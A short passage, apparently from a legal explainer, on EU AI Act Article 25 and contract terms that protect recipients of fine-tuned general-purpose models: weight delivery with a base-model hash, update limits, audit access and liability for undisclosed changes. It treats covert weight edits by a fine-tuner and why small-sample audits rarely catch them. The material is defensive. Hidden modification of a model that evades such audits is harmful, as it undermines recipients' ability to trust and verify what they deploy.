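Article 25 doesn't explicitly require a supplier to deliver the model's weights, limit the size of an update or pay compensation for undisclosed changes. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models don't cover liability either. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it isn't always clear whether the original provider or the modifier is responsible for compliance, and outlines ways to deal with this in a contract.

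A recipient can ask for terms that match the available technical checks:

- **Delivery of weights.** The fine-tuner delivers the full set of fine-tuned weights and identifies the base model by its published hash. The recipient can then subtract W0 and test the exact file it will use.
- **A stated update policy.** The contract sets a limit for each matrix and names the measure, the numerical precision and the treatment of rounding.
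- **Access for audit.** The fine-tuner keeps the training data, settings and intermediate states, and commits to them before learning which parts an auditor will check.
- **Liability for undisclosed changes.** The fine-tuner lists every change, including edits made outside training, and pays an agreed sum if the recipient finds another.

The sum a fine-tuner owes for breaking the contract has to be many times what they could gain by cheating, because an audit of a small sample would rarely catch a small change. Contracts don't protect against a stranger who posts a model online and never signs one.
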